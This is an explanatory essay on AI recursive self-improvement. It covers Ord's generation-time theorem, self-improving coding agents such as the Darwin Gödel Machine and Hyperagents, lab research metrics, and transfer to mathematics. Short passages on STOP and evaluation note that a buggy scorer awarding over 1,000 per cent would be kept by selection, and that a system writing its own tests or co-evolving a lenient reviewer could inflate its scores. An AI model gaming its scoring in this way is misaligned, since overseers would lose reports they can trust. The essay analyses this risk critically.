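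In this model, blow-up therefore requires λ to exceed β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by about 15 per cent. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13 per cent.

One can estimate which exponent is larger using data from the period when people did the research. If efficiency and research effort both grew at steady percentage rates, the added effort must have just offset the added difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. This means λ is larger than β if efficiency grew faster than effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes from data on AI software that efficiency probably did grow faster.

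The result assumes that research labour is the only input that matters. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that researchers also need computing power for experiments, and that better software may not reduce the amount they need. If it doesn't, the model overstates the likelihood of a blow-up. But the model is cautious in assuming that nobody adds computers.

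Ord observes that the model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, not of intelligence. The systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so their progress might be faster than the model implies, but we cannot calculate how much faster from the equation.

It also does not show whether growth is bounded. For any value of r, A eventually passes every finite level, though this may take an extremely long time. Diminishing returns alone never stop growth in this equation, because its form does not allow a ceiling. If we believe there is one, we have to add it. Ord does so by subtracting a term that is negligible at first but later dominates, as overcrowding does in a growing population.

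### Ord's theorem

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but machines arrive in generations. A laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls this period the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether a blow-up is possible.

If every generation takes a year, only ten generations fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so ability after ten years is finite, however large the steps are. Suppose each machine's ability is the square of its maker's. Starting from 10, ability rises to 100, 10,000, 100 million and so on. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite on every date. The same is true of shorter generations, as long as they have some minimum length, even a second.

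Ord's theorem states that ability has a finite-time blow-up if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in ability add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, ability never exceeds its starting value plus that total. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and ability passes every level within that time.

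Solomonoff's series satisfies the first condition, since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years. The total can be finite even if the times don't halve. Suppose the first generation takes two years and design speed rises with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation takes a hundredth as long as the first and the hundredth takes a ten-thousandth as long. All the generations then fit into about 3.3 years. If speed rises only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation takes a tenth as long as the first and the hundredth takes a hundredth as long, the total time has no limit and there is no blow-up.

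Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each machine multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current ability, but the generation times shrink only as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Ability grows extremely fast but never blows up. In another, the gains themselves shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, but ability still blows up because the generation times shrink very slightly faster than that.

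Similarly, a doubling time that shrinks towards zero does not imply a blow-up. If ability is squared in every one-year generation, its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but there is no blow-up because each generation still takes a year. Researchers who report only how fast ability is doubling leave out the generation time, which the theorem depends on.

### Explosive growth without a blow-up

Generation times almost certainly cannot shrink to zero. Ord lists loops of very different lengths. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and finding a better way to train a large model takes months. Rewriting the software around a finished model may take seconds, but a loop that improved only that software would probably soon run out of improvements.

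A minimum generation time still allows extremely fast growth. Suppose that speeds double as in Solomonoff's series, but that no generation can take less than a week. The first seven doublings take just under four years and make the machines 128 times as fast. After that, speeds double every week. If nothing else limited growth, the next year would bring 52 doublings, a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion. This is ordinary exponential growth, and no quantity becomes infinite, but it would still be fast enough to worry people living through it.

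Ord thinks an explosion would plausibly go through several phases. At first, human research drives exponential growth. As AI systems take over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises. When generations cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until ability levels off near some ceiling. The ceiling might come from the laws of physics, or much earlier from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

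Progress can be dangerously fast even if the shape of its growth curve never changes. Ord points out that if AI research went ten times as fast, a year would bring what had previously taken a decade. Society would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability. Ruling out a blow-up therefore does not show that the growth will be manageable.

### Why past growth cannot settle the matter

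Suppose ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. In the equation with A^r, rising growth rates imply that r is greater than 1 and that ability will blow up. But the rates could keep rising by ten percentage points a month indefinitely, and ability would still be finite on every date. Ord shows that many other equations also produce faster-than-exponential growth without blowing up.

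A ceiling can be just as hard to see in advance. Suppose ability grows exponentially at first and levels off at 1,000,000, as a population does in the standard logistic model. When ability reaches 1,000, its growth rate is only 0.1 per cent lower than it would be without a ceiling. A rate of 50 per cent a year would have fallen to 49.95 per cent, and no existing measurement of AI progress is precise enough to detect this. Von Foerster's formula for human population matched estimates going back centuries, but within decades of its publication it no longer fitted the actual population.

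Both conditions of the theorem concern the whole endless series, but any record covers only its beginning. Strong growth so far could level off, and a disappointing period could be followed by much faster growth. The measurements are also rough, so if r is close to 1, small errors determine the forecast.

Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for explosive growth, and a measured r below 1 as some evidence against it. It would also help to know whether r is rising or falling, how long a generation takes now, and how much shorter a generation could become. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. How quickly anyone could train and test a new model is partly an engineering question, and engineers can investigate it without waiting to see how the series continues.

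## Measuring whether AI systems get better at improving AI

A new AI model is usually built with more chips, more data, and engineers who have learned from building the last one. If the new model is better, it is hard to tell from that alone how much of the improvement came from AI. The ability-explosion argument depends on AI's contribution, because it requires later systems to be better at building their successors.

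A fair test would keep the other causes constant:

1. Take an earlier and a later system from the same series.
2. Give both the same starting model, the same computing budget and the same help from people.
3. Have each of them build a successor from that starting model.
4. Compare the two successors on an outside task, and then give them the same building assignment.

Suppose the starting model scores 20 on a programming test. The earlier system raises that score to 40, and the later one raises it to 50. Since nothing else differed, the later system is better at improving models. For design ability to keep growing, the successor that scores 50 must be able to raise the same starting model above 50, say to 60. If it also raises it only to 50, design ability has stopped growing, however good the successor is at programming.

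A higher task score cannot replace this test, because something outside the system may have caused the improvement and because, as Walsh notes, doing a task is different from improving at it. Comparing published results does not help much either. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites two self-improving agents tested on the same 60 programming tasks, one scoring 56.7 per cent and a later one 78.3 per cent. They ran on different language models, so the scores don't show which agent is better at improving itself.

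### A program that improves itself

In an early experiment, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) directly measured the ability to improve programs. They started with a short program called an improver, which sends another program to a language model, asks for better versions and keeps the one that scores highest. They then ran the improver on its own code, and ran the resulting improver on itself again.

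The researchers scored an improver by giving it a weak solution to a puzzle and measuring how good the solution was after the improver had revised it. In the puzzle, a hidden rule labels strings of ten bits according to whether certain positions contain an odd number of 1s. Some of the labels are wrong, and a solution has to predict the labels of new strings.

With OpenAI's GPT-4, average performance on fresh puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five kinds of problem not used in its development. On the logic problem 3-SAT, its solutions scored 75.1 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for the original. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, its solutions scored 22.1 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for the original.

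With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, performance got worse. Only 12 per cent of the GPT-3.5 runs produced an improvement of at least 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed changes that did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the improver's longer code. The procedure was the same each time, so whether performance rose or fell depended on the language model. Because the procedure could not change that model, Zelikman and colleagues did not regard it as full recursive self-improvement. They also warned that an improver that does better on puzzles is not necessarily better at improving itself.

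The scores could also be plainly wrong. When a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, the scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent. A person can spot the error, but a procedure that selects for high scores would keep the change that produced it.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-improvement to a *coding agent*, a language model with tools for reading, running and editing software. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it uses test results instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of earlier agents and uses them to produce new ones.

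The search began with one simple agent and ran for 80 rounds. In each round it picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined the records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The child joined the archive if it could still edit software.

The best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of repair jobs in Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A software engineer might have made many of the same changes. The evolved agent could replace a chosen passage instead of a whole file, made several attempts at each task, and called a language model again to choose between them.

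Zhang and colleagues then repeated the search with the original agent, rather than its descendants, making all the modifications. The language model and the archive stayed the same, so this comparison comes close to the fair test. Gains came early and soon tapered off, whereas the full system kept improving. This is evidence that the later agents were better at improving agents. Another version, which kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, also did worse than the full system because one bad modification made all later progress harder.

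However, the language model itself never changed. The best agent on SWE-bench still used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with better tools and a better routine. The tools also helped a different model. When the researchers substituted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. But somebody else had trained both models, and Zhang and colleagues left retraining to future work because of its cost. A single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

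They also relied on the stated assumption that an agent with a higher programming score is better at modifying itself. Their reason was that modifying a coding agent is a programming task. Yet some agents in their search scored lower than their parents and still led to better descendants.

### When good agents have poor descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption. After each search, they compared two scores for every agent: the score the search had used to decide which agents to develop, and the best score among the agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. If agents that program well reliably produced descendants that also program well, the two scores would be correlated.

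An agent's own score only weakly predicted its descendants' best results. A *correlation* of 1 means that one number predicts the other perfectly along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, another self-improving coding agent, it was 0.44 and 0.27, respectively. Squaring these figures shows that an agent's own score accounted for between 7 and 20 per cent of the variation in its descendants' best results.

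An agent might score well because of a trick that suits the test but leaves its code hard to modify. A mediocre agent might have a tidy design on which its descendants can build. Wang and colleagues therefore score an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. They add up the tests that all the members of the clade have passed and divide by the number of tests they have taken. An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking:

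| | Agent's own tests | Tests of its two children | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 | 20 of 60 and 22 of 60 | 72 of 180, or 40 per cent |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 | 33 of 60 and 36 of 60 | 93 of 180, or 52 per cent |

A search based only on an agent's own tests would develop A, while one based on the clade would favour B. For each agent, the Huxley–Gödel Machine draws a random value from the range that the results so far make plausible, then develops the agent with the highest draw. It does this instead of always choosing the highest clade score because a clade with few tests may have scored low by chance. The range is wide when there are few tests, so new agents can still be chosen. As the budget runs out, the draws stay closer to the recorded scores.

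Clade scores predicted the best descendant much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing that descendant from the scores so that the predictions did not already include the answer. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the correlation falls to 0.51 on the SWE-bench tasks, not far above the other two systems' 0.41 and 0.44, but rises to 0.87 on Polyglot.

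The Huxley–Gödel Machine's main practical gain was in processor time. Its search took 517 hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it could create and test agents in parallel. Starting from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, it found one that solved 34, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for SICA. The two-task lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine could easily be luck.

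The clade score avoids circularity as a measure of design ability because its values come from programming tests that don't depend on ancestry. But a child starts with a copy of its parent's code, so an agent that is poor at editing may still produce good children by passing on good code. Finding out which of two agents is the better designer would require having both work on the same code.

### Moving the improver to a new job

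*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring whether AI systems get better at improving AI. The paper argues that the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system from work also led by Jenny Zhang, could improve its own ability to improve only because its task was programming. The earlier system also used a fixed, handwritten procedure to decide what an agent should change next.

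A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the job, and a meta agent that modifies both the task agent and itself. Researchers evolved hyperagents on two jobs at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. Accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from 0 to 71 per cent on unseen papers. When the meta agent could not modify itself, accuracy stayed at 0.

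The team then tested the evolved hyperagents on a new task, grading solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. The researchers froze the meta agent, gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader, and measured the gain. They combined evolved and original parts to tell which part was responsible for the gain. Each figure is the median of five runs.

| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | Gain in grading accuracy |
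|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| Original | Evolved | 10 points |
| Evolved | Original | 62 points |
| Evolved | Evolved | 63 points |

The rows that start from the original task agent use the same language model, starting code and number of attempts, and differ only in the improver. So the evolved meta agent was better at improving a system, and was not just passing on good code. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its acquired habits of recording how each version scored and keeping notes on what to try next. In one note, it wrote that one version judged papers accurately but too harshly, that a later one was better balanced, and that the next should combine their strengths. Such habits help with almost any job, which would explain why they carried over. But a system can start keeping records only once, so the next gain has to come from something else.

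The 62-point gain should also be discounted somewhat, because part of it came from learning the required answer format. The original task agent scored zero because it did not use that format. In most runs, however, the original meta agent failed to fix even this problem in 50 attempts.

In a longer experiment, the team let both the evolved and the original hyperagents go on modifying themselves for 200 attempts. The original ones nearly caught up, reaching 61 per cent against 64 for the evolved ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evolved hyperagents had a head start, but there is no good evidence that they could get further in the end. A grader designed by people scored 67 per cent on the same test.

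The improver in these experiments built a grader, and nobody tested whether the grader could build anything. The results therefore support one step of the inductive argument, for software around a fixed language model, but they do not show that the step can be repeated. Zhang and colleagues write that they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

People also chose the tasks and wrote the rules for testing agents and selecting parents. Other researchers have begun to move some of this work into the search. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) uses a judge that compares agents in pairs, and selects parents by the resulting ranking. It also describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent. The search then no longer depends on a fixed judge, but its results are harder to interpret. A rising score may come from better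 agents or from a more lenient reviewer, and only a test outside the search can distinguish the two.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own model

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, slightly changed how its own language model is trained. It has Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically, and uses the best programs as the starting point for further proposals. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, which made that operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The agent's experiments took days, whereas engineers would have needed weeks for this kind of optimization.

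Google DeepMind (2026) says the system has since become a regular tool for optimizing the design of its next AI chips. In two days, it also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

This is a real loop, since Gemini helped make Gemini's training faster. But the operation it improved is only part of training, so a 23 per cent gain there reduced total training time by only 1 per cent. If each new model saved another 1 per cent, halving the training time would take 69 models. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also notes that a gain in training cost alone does not establish the premises for an ascent in capability.

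AlphaEvolve also works only where a program can score its proposals automatically. That makes it well suited to speeding up code but less useful for deciding what kind of model to build next.

### What the laboratories count

Companies that build the most advanced models replace the language model with each generation, so their figures bear on the part that the experiments keep fixed. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 46 per cent of the tasks they were given without help, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

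A doubling in seven months is strong evidence that the agents have become more useful for AI research, but weaker evidence about their ability to build a successor. The rate depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers learned to pick suitable tasks, the rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If they handed over more ambitious tasks, the rate would understate the agents' progress. The comparison also does not hold computing power constant. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

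The tasks are also short compared with the work of building a model. If a project required five such tasks in a row, each with a 46 per cent chance of success, agents would finish it about 2 per cent of the time unless somebody repaired the failures. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

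Anthropic instead measures the share of the work that AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. This share can grow without research speeding up, for instance if Claude leads many small studies that nobody would otherwise have done. If the ratings are sound, the increase suggests that Claude is taking over some of the planning as well as the implementation.

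The most quoted figure is the least informative about design. Infobae (October 2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* that Anthropic also disclosed that each engineer now contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. That does not make research 45 times as fast, because its slower steps limit its speed. If writing code used to take a third of a project's time and now took none, the project would go only 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

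An estimate of how much AI speeds up research would come closer to what the argument needs, since it measures progress rather than activity. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies mainly on such an estimate for one laboratory. Because of that estimate, all the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

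To calculate a speed-up, the forecasters have to estimate how fast a laboratory would have worked without AI, because nobody can observe that. A speed-up can also be large without growing. If AI makes research three times as fast as it would be without AI, both this year and next, progress is quicker than before, but the newer AI contributes no more than the older one. An explosion of ability would require the speed-up to increase from model to model because the models themselves improve, not because they run on more chips. Forecasters with shorter timelines have made a serious judgement that this will happen, but they have not measured it.

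### Choosing what to try

Researchers spend much of their time deciding which ideas deserve an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can make this judgement by giving them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would agree half of the time on average, and with only 92 pairs it would do at least as well as the best model in about one attempt out of 25.

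Newer models have not done better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. These models are much better at programming than their predecessors, so judgement about research does not seem to improve automatically with other abilities. However, the test is small, and the human figure of 77 per cent suggests that the right answer is often debatable. A model that disagrees with the experts could also be right, though being right by chance would not show good judgement.

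Poor judgement matters less when ideas are easy to test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents to work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. They could test many ideas and keep whatever worked, as the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve do. A laboratory cannot train a hundred versions of its largest model to see which is best. Judgement is most valuable here, because the laboratory has to choose from small experiments and hope that the results hold at full size.

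### Where people still close the loop

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks that none of this comes near a self-sustaining process. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve improve parts of their own problem-solving machinery, but he considers improving components under human direction radically different from creating a loop that keeps itself going. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory. Chemists have made substantial progress with individual components of a cell, but reactions that succeed in isolation can fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has yet assembled a living cell from simple chemicals.

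Coding agents improve the software around a fixed model, AlphaEvolve speeds up training, and the agents in *PostTrainBench* train small models. Nobody has shown that these improvements still work when a single system has to make all of them repeatedly.

Klainerman, however, asks for improvement without continuing human intervention, which is more than the argument requires. The fair test is whether the gains compound, which is a separate question from whether people take part. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for everything from a process in which people do almost all the work to one in which AI does all of it. If each model made the same researchers more productive than the last model did, gains could compound with people involved at every stage, although the people would limit the pace by lengthening the generation time. A system could also run for years without any human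 help, but its gains could level off after the first week.

The review in Zhang and colleagues' paper on introspection distinguishes *weak* self-improvement, in which a fixed method makes a system better at its tasks, from *strong* self-improvement, in which the capacity to improve also gets better. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind, and point out that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on outside tests and on criteria that people have written. The transfer results in *Hyperagents* are a partial exception, because the capacity to improve did get better, though in an experiment rather than in a deployed product. Depending on outside tests is not a defect in itself, since a system that wrote its own tests could give itself any score.

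There is strong evidence that AI helps people design AI, and it has become much stronger during 2026. A few experiments also provide good evidence that a system can make itself better at making improvements, for at least one step, as long as the language model stays the same. There is no comparable evidence of a trained model building a model that is better than itself at building models. At present, people choose the goals and tests, decide which large models to train, supply the computing power, and judge whether the result is good enough to replace the last one.

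A laboratory could look for the missing evidence with models it already has. It could have last year's model and this year's each train a copy of the same small untrained model, with the same number of chips, two weeks and no human help. It could then give the two newly trained models the same training task and see which does better, and whether either can do it at all.

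## Testing whether the gains carry over to mathematics and other abilities

Suppose a laboratory ran this comparison every year and found each year's model better at training models than the last. People outside the laboratory would have little reason to care unless the models also improved at something else, such as finding drugs or proving theorems. Most such abilities do not amplify themselves. A machine that is good at proving theorems cannot normally build a better prover, so theorem proving will explode only if it improves along with the ability to design machines.

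### The correlation premise

Chalmers's second premise supplies this link by requiring G, here design ability, to loosely track H, the ability people care about, so that a high enough G guarantees any chosen level of H. He treats this as a separate question for each H. He finds a link with scientific ability more plausible than one with happiness, and he suspects that intelligence may correlate more with skill at calculating than with wisdom.

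The premise is demanding because it is a guarantee, so a critic can defeat it by describing a machine that could reach any level of design ability while remaining poor at mathematics. Such a machine might design chips and training methods brilliantly without knowing what a proof is. Chalmers therefore offers two less demanding versions.

In one of them, the link only has to hold within a single class of systems, such as language models trained on a wide range of subjects. The chip designer that knows no mathematics doesn't belong to this class, so it is no longer a counterexample.

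Restricting the link between design ability and mathematical ability to a class of systems helps only if the same class also supports the explosion in design ability. Suppose design ability amplifies itself only among programs that search for better chips, and correlates with mathematical ability only among language models. Then no single series of machines has both links, and mathematical ability does not explode. Chalmers's formal statement avoids this problem by using one class for both links. The definition of the class also must not mention the link to mathematics. If the class is defined as systems whose mathematics improves with their design ability, the premise is true by definition, and the only remaining doubt is whether machines can keep building such systems.

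In the other version, G tracks H′, the capacity to build systems with H. In Chalmers's example, H is happiness: a better designer need not be happier, but it may well be better at creating happy systems. These systems could be its successors or what Chalmers calls offshoots, which lie outside the main line of descent.

### How a poor mathematician could build a good one

If design ability tracks H′, a designer that can barely prove anything could still build an excellent prover, much as AlphaZero's designers built a chess player far better than themselves. Suppose the human level is 100 for both designing and proving. Every machine in a series has a proving ability of only 5, but each can build a prover with an ability of up to 10 × √G.

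| Designer's G | Designer's own proving ability | Best prover it can build |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 10,000 |

If each machine has 10 per cent more G than its maker, G rises from 100 to 10,000 in 49 generations and to a million in 97. By then the series can produce a prover a hundred times the human level, although none of the designers has become better at mathematics.

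Only the end of Chalmers's proof has to change:

1. G passes every finite level, as before.
2. Take any level y of proving ability. Some level x of G guarantees that a designer can build a prover above y. *(Loose tracking of H′)*
3. Some machine in the series has more G than x, so it can build a prover above y.
4. It builds one. *(No defeaters)*

The original version did not need line 4, because its designers were themselves the mathematicians. In this version, somebody has to decide to build a machine that proves theorems. If the machines in the series worked only on creating better designers, they could be able to create great mathematicians without ever doing so.

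The designer also has to recognize a good prover. This is unusually easy in mathematics because people can write proofs in programming languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step. A designer could give each version of its prover the same 1,000 statements, count the proofs that pass, and keep the best version. It could do this without understanding any of the proofs, whereas it could not build a composer this way without an ear for music.

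*Hyperagents* provides some experimental support for this version. Its improvers had evolved on the tasks of reviewing papers and writing reward functions, yet they built much better graders for Olympiad mathematics. However, they ran on language models that already knew a lot of mathematics, so the result supports a link between design ability and H′ but does not show that a designer's ignorance of mathematics would do no harm.

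### What happens when a model trains on one subject

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a model on one subject and testing it on others, as Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did with mathematics in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Their study looks for links from mathematics to other abilities, whereas the explosion argument needs a link from design ability to mathematics. But the study still gives some idea of how closely connected separate abilities are in a language model.

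Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 published models that developers had trained further for reasoning. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. Because the models differed in many ways, the team also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by different methods.

One copy learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates worked examples. A larger model wrote the examples, and the team kept only those with correct final answers. Another copy learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The scores are percentages.

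| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

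The two methods produced models that were almost equally good at mathematics. But the model trained to imitate solutions got worse at programming, conversation and following instructions, while the one trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts improved or held steady on all three. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had changed the model's internal workings less. It mainly changed the model's use of logical words such as "But" and "So" in its mathematical answers, whereas imitation also affected many words irrelevant to the task.

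The summary measure, the *transferability index*, makes the transfer look stronger than it is. It divides a model's average percentage gain on other tests by its average percentage gain in mathematics. For the model that learned by reinforcement, the index was 79.6 for other kinds of reasoning. Most of this comes from the planning test, where the rise from 10.7 to 65.4 counts as a gain of 511 per cent, while the rise in science counts as 35 per cent. The model that imitated solutions improved just as much at planning, so both may only have learned to answer such questions in the expected form. Another copy got an index of 741.5 because its gain in mathematics, by which the index divides, was the smallest.

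The individual scores are more informative. They show that whether an ability carries over depends on how a system learned it, as well as on which two abilities are involved. This favours the version of Chalmers's premise that needs only one class of systems, since the link could hold among models that learn by reinforcement even if it fails among models that learn by imitation. But even with reinforcement, the gains were very uneven. The score for competition mathematics rose fourfold, while the score for following instructions barely moved. Loose tracking requires H to pass any chosen level eventually, so it is a bad sign if H stays flat while G multiplies. We can't tell from a single model with 14 billion parameters what larger ones would do.

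### Why scores that rise together prove little

The extra chips, data and experience behind a newer AI model would raise its scores in programming, mathematics and science even if none of these abilities helped any other. This *common-cause problem* also arises in a primary school. Pupils who read better tend to be better at arithmetic, largely because both skills improve with age, but coaching a seven-year-old in reading would not improve the child's arithmetic.

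Chalmers's premise requires only that design ability and mathematical ability go together in the systems that people and machines go on to build. Design ability need not cause mathematical ability, because a common cause would be enough as long as it kept operating. But it might stop operating when machines take over the designing. Laboratories now train models on both mathematics and programming because they want both abilities. An automated designer with the sole aim of building better designers might drop mathematics as a waste of computing power, and scores that had risen together for years would then diverge. If good designing depends on general reasoning that mathematics also uses, the scores would continue to rise together.

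A laboratory could test which is closer to the truth by extending the fair test from the last section. It would have a weaker and a stronger designer each build the best designer it could, then test both successors on mathematics, which neither designer was trying to improve. If the stronger designer's successor repeatedly did better at mathematics too, the link between design ability and mathematical ability would not depend on people choosing to train for both.

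Some abilities have not improved along with the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra belongs to a series of models that has solved open problems in mathematics, but it scored below chance at picking the better of two proposals for safety research.

### Where nobody can grade the answer

Choosing between research proposals is hard to practise, because no program can mark the answer. Ord thinks this could limit what an explosion achieves. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer automatically. Performance may level off on tasks that lack a clean, automatic way to rate the results, and Ord argues that current designs and training methods might not succeed at them even with unlimited computing power. The efficiency of AI systems could then become infinite in theory while the systems remained worse than people at some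 kinds of intellectual work.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, imagines a world where AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. A system that planned ten thousand weddings in simulation would have no reliable score to learn from, and neither would one that tried to bring about world peace or happiness.

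Some mathematics also used to be hard to check automatically. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that require complete arguments instead of short answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review. An expert may need days to read one proof, which is far too slow for training on millions of attempts. Writing proofs in Lean removes this bottleneck because a computer can check them.

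Other abilities lie in between. A clinical trial shows fairly clearly whether a new drug works, but it takes years. A designer of AI chemists would therefore have to train them on quicker measurements, such as how well a molecule sticks to its target, and hope that these predict the result in patients.

Ord is right to say only that performance *may* level off. Huan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model only for correct answers in mathematics, yet it also got better at answering questions in conversation. Training graded abilities can therefore improve ungraded ones, though we don't know by how much.

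### Mathematics as the test case

If gains in design ability carry over to any other valuable ability, they should carry over to mathematics, where answers can be checked and experiments require few resources. In 2026, AI's mathematical ability improved faster than most forecasters expected.

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Paul Erdős made the conjecture in 1946, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes it as simple to explain and mathematically deep. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in August the company's models solved or made substantial progress on ten more long-standing problems.

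On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, only one of the seven had been solved before. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. The proof shows that they can break down at a singularity. It concerns only the equations and does not change what real water can do.

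OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. Williams puts the number at 706. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which counts 377 and says most of them came from a single prompt. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

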